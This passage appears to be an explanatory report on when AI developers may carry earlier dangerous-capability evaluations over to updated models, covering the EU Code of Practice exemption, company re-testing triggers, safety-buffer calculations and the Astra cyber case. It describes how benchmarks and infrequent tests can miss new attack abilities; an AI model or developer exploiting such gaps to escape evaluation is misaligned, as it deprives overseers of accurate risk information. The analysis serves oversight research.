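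Relying on the old result does no harm unless it is wrong for the new version. The company can compromise by repeating only part of the assessment, but it has to know which abilities the update could have changed.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Following the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later.

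Any signatory to the Code may reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The Code also removes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, a company compares the new model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A company that developed the reference model is presumed to know it well enough.

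The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
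3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

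The status removes or reduces these duties:

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, for the company's most capable models | Not required if the status holds for every identified risk |
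| Publish a summary of the report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The company must still identify risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. In its report to the AI Office, it must justify the claim that both models meet their conditions and explain why no outsider evaluated the new one. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

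The exemption saves effort where a new assessment would probably reveal little, such as for a smaller model from the same family. But the company itself decides whether the exemption applies, and if it decides that it does, there are no outside evaluators who might disagree. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having passed the Code's assessment.

The benchmark condition depends heavily on what counts as a negligible margin. If a company ran ten independent benchmarks on two equally capable models and allowed no margin, the new model would score no higher than the old one on all ten only about once in a thousand times. A generous margin could instead let small gains accumulate over many updates, because the Code does not expressly prevent a company from using a model that qualified this way as the reference for the next one. If each of ten updates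 gained one percentage point, each gain might seem negligible, but the score would rise from 30% to 40%. Comparing every update with the last fully assessed version would prevent this drift.

### An update that matches on every benchmark

Suppose the update fine-tunes the model on 20,000 records of professional security testers breaking into company networks with permission. The old and new versions both score 84% on a test of general knowledge, and both solve 12 of the 40 exercises. The old version has passed a full assessment, so it can serve as the reference.

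The update seems to meet the benchmark condition, but the benchmarks could miss an improvement in the skill the company trained. Each exercise involves one short program, while the company used the records to train the model to move from one computer to another over many hours.

The update fails the condition on known differences, at least for cyberattacks. The company knows it trained the model in a sensitive field and can foresee that this might make the model better at attacks. To show that the risk had not materially increased, it would have to test the model on long attacks, which is much of the work it hoped to avoid. If the old version was useful only to someone attacking a single program and the new one could attack a whole network, the company might also have to consider a new way of causing harm.

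The old results for biological weapons might still apply, since the new training had nothing to do with biology. The company should still check that the fine-tuning has not weakened the model's refusals, because the Code counts a change in safeguards as a relevant difference.

The outcome depends on what the company knows and can foresee. If it had bought a large mixed dataset without noticing the security records, it might have honestly reported that it knew of no difference. A regulator should therefore ask what was in the new training data before looking at benchmark scores.

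OpenAI gives some specialised models their own ratings. One is GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which the company rated "Critical" in November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber "High". These two ratings can't be used to work out how much the specialised training contributed, because the models also belong to different generations.

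### What makes a company test again

Early company frameworks relied heavily on effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

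Compute is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to the effects of small updates. A company could make 139 updates that each increase compute by 1% without reaching a fourfold increase. Fine-tuning on the security records would add very little compute, but a few training steps can be enough to bring back suppressed knowledge.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, and may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish this analysis within 30 days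 of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides when an extra analysis is due. The fixed reporting schedule partly compensates for this, since a release that doesn't trigger its own analysis should still appear in the next report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on the type of change. It covers new frontier models intended for release, incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains, and existing models whose earlier findings no longer apply because the company has changed how it offers them, for example by publishing their weights. In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on how its practices meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was revising the framework,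 according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Like Anthropic's "significantly more capable", this wording is circular, because the company needs some quick test to find out whether the model has improved enough to need testing. If the quick test misses an improvement, the company won't run the thorough one.

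The EU Code combines all these kinds of trigger. Signatories choose when to run lighter tests, and may base the schedule on time, training compute, stage of development or users' access. They must update their report and repeat the full assessment if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The examples in the European Commission's text include further training, new tools, more computing time during use, a serious incident with a similar model, and better evaluation methods. An old result can therefore stop being valid even if the weights haven't changed. If a company deliberately makes a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

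### The safety buffer

Companies do not test continuously, so they need some reason to think that a model will not become dangerous between tests. They usually rely on a safety buffer. They test for a precursor ability, which a model would presumably acquire before the dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot exploit a planted flaw in a short program probably cannot attack a well-defended network. If the precursor is absent, they conclude that the model can improve for some time before it becomes dangerous.

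Let w be the effective compute at which tests first detect the precursor, d the effective compute at which the dangerous ability appears, and r the factor by which compute grows between tests. In the worst case, the company tests just before w, finds nothing, and does not test again until compute has grown to almost r × w. It still gets a warning in time if

$$r\le b,\qquad b=\frac{d}{w}$$

where b is the size of the buffer. Anthropic's original policy specified a sixfold buffer. With a test after every fourfold increase, compute could still grow by half after the worst-timed warning before the dangerous ability appeared. Better tools or fine-tuning could use up that remainder if they improved the model as much as 50% more compute would.

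Barnett and Thiergart describe three scenarios for such tests. In the favourable one, a test detects the precursor early enough for the company to prepare safeguards. In another, the precursor appears first, but the tests are too far apart and the model becomes dangerous before the next one. If the timing of the tests is random relative to the model's progress, measured by the logarithm of compute, the chance that a test falls within the buffer is

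$$\frac{\ln b}{\ln r}\qquad\text{when } r>b$$

With a twofold buffer and a test after every fourfold increase, the company would get its warning only half the time.

In the remaining scenario, there is no warning. The dangerous ability might arise together with the precursor or by a route that does not require it, so testing for the precursor more often would not help.

Developers defend carrying results over by arguing that abilities have mostly improved gradually. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied instead on observations and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also argued that testing less often allowed more thorough work.

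If poor elicitation hides the precursor until compute has doubled, the point of detection, w, also doubles, and a sixfold buffer shrinks to threefold. That buffer is too small if the company tests only at every fourfold increase in compute. Better elicitation could therefore protect the company more than testing somewhat more often would.

The argument from gradual progress is weaker because an average over many tasks can rise smoothly while a single ability appears abruptly, as happened in some of the small models retrained from different seeds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this possibility as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, noting that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

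Anthropic had already dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying that evaluation science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That standard was probably more honest than an unsupported figure, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

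The tests of Astra, an OpenAI model, show how late a warning can come. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

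OpenAI found the risk in tests before releasing the model, so it had time to strengthen the safeguards for customers. But Astra may already have had the ability when the August evaluations began. To protect the company during development, a buffer would have had to trigger a warning when an earlier version was tested.

### A procedure for carrying a result over

A company that wants to rely on an old result could follow five steps. The Code requires its signatories to carry out parts of these steps, and the other parts are proposals.

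| Step | What the Code requires | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| State which variants the result covers | Describe the versions on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ | Define in advance which future updates the result would cover |
| Test the extremes | Consider the most advanced versions, those with the fewest safeguards, and widely used ones | Also test the limits of permitted fine-tuning, tools and computing time |
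| Use common tasks | Compare benchmark scores with the reference model when claiming similar safety | Give both versions the same tasks, scaffold and budget, and add unseen tasks |
| Report the margin to the threshold | Justify the safety margin to the AI Office | Publish the distance in numbers, with its uncertainty |
| Name the changes that void the result | List foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail | Attach a measurable limit to each condition |

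A useful description of the versions covered might be "this model and any version compressed to at least eight bits per weight, with up to 50 million tokens per task and no further training on security material". A regulator could then see at once that the version trained on network break-ins is not covered.

A company can test fewer versions if ability rises or falls steadily between the extremes. It would test the least compressed version, with the largest token budget and without refusals, and assume that the others can do less. That assumption can be wrong, because even random changes sometimes raise a score. The company should therefore also test a few other versions chosen at random from the set.

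Common tasks make it possible to repeat only part of an assessment. The 40 exercises are too few, because with 12 successes the one-sided 95% upper bound on the old version's success rate is 43%, already above the threshold. Suppose instead that the old version had solved 120 of 400, which gives an upper bound of 34%. The company then runs both versions on 100 of those exercises, chosen at random. Each version solves five that the other fails, and they agree on the remaining 90. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

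$$\frac{\sqrt{5+5}}{100}\approx 3.2\%$$

so the new version is, with 95% confidence, at most about 5 percentage points better. Adding this to the old bound gives 39%, just below the threshold, with at least 90% confidence in the combined claim. If the company had rerun only 40 exercises, and each version had solved two that the other failed, the bound would be 42%, and the old result would not be enough.

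This calculation covers only sampling error. It assumes that the company elicited both versions' abilities equally well and that the update's training data did not include the exercises. The company should therefore add some new exercises, and leave a wider margin if the new version might benefit from a scaffold that nobody has tried.

The list of changes that void the result should include events outside the company's control. For the invented model, these might be a published scaffold that raises similar models' scores by more than 5 points, a theft of the weights, or a real attack using a comparable model. Changes by the company would include any fine-tuning on security material, a new tool that runs code, and a token budget above the tested limit.
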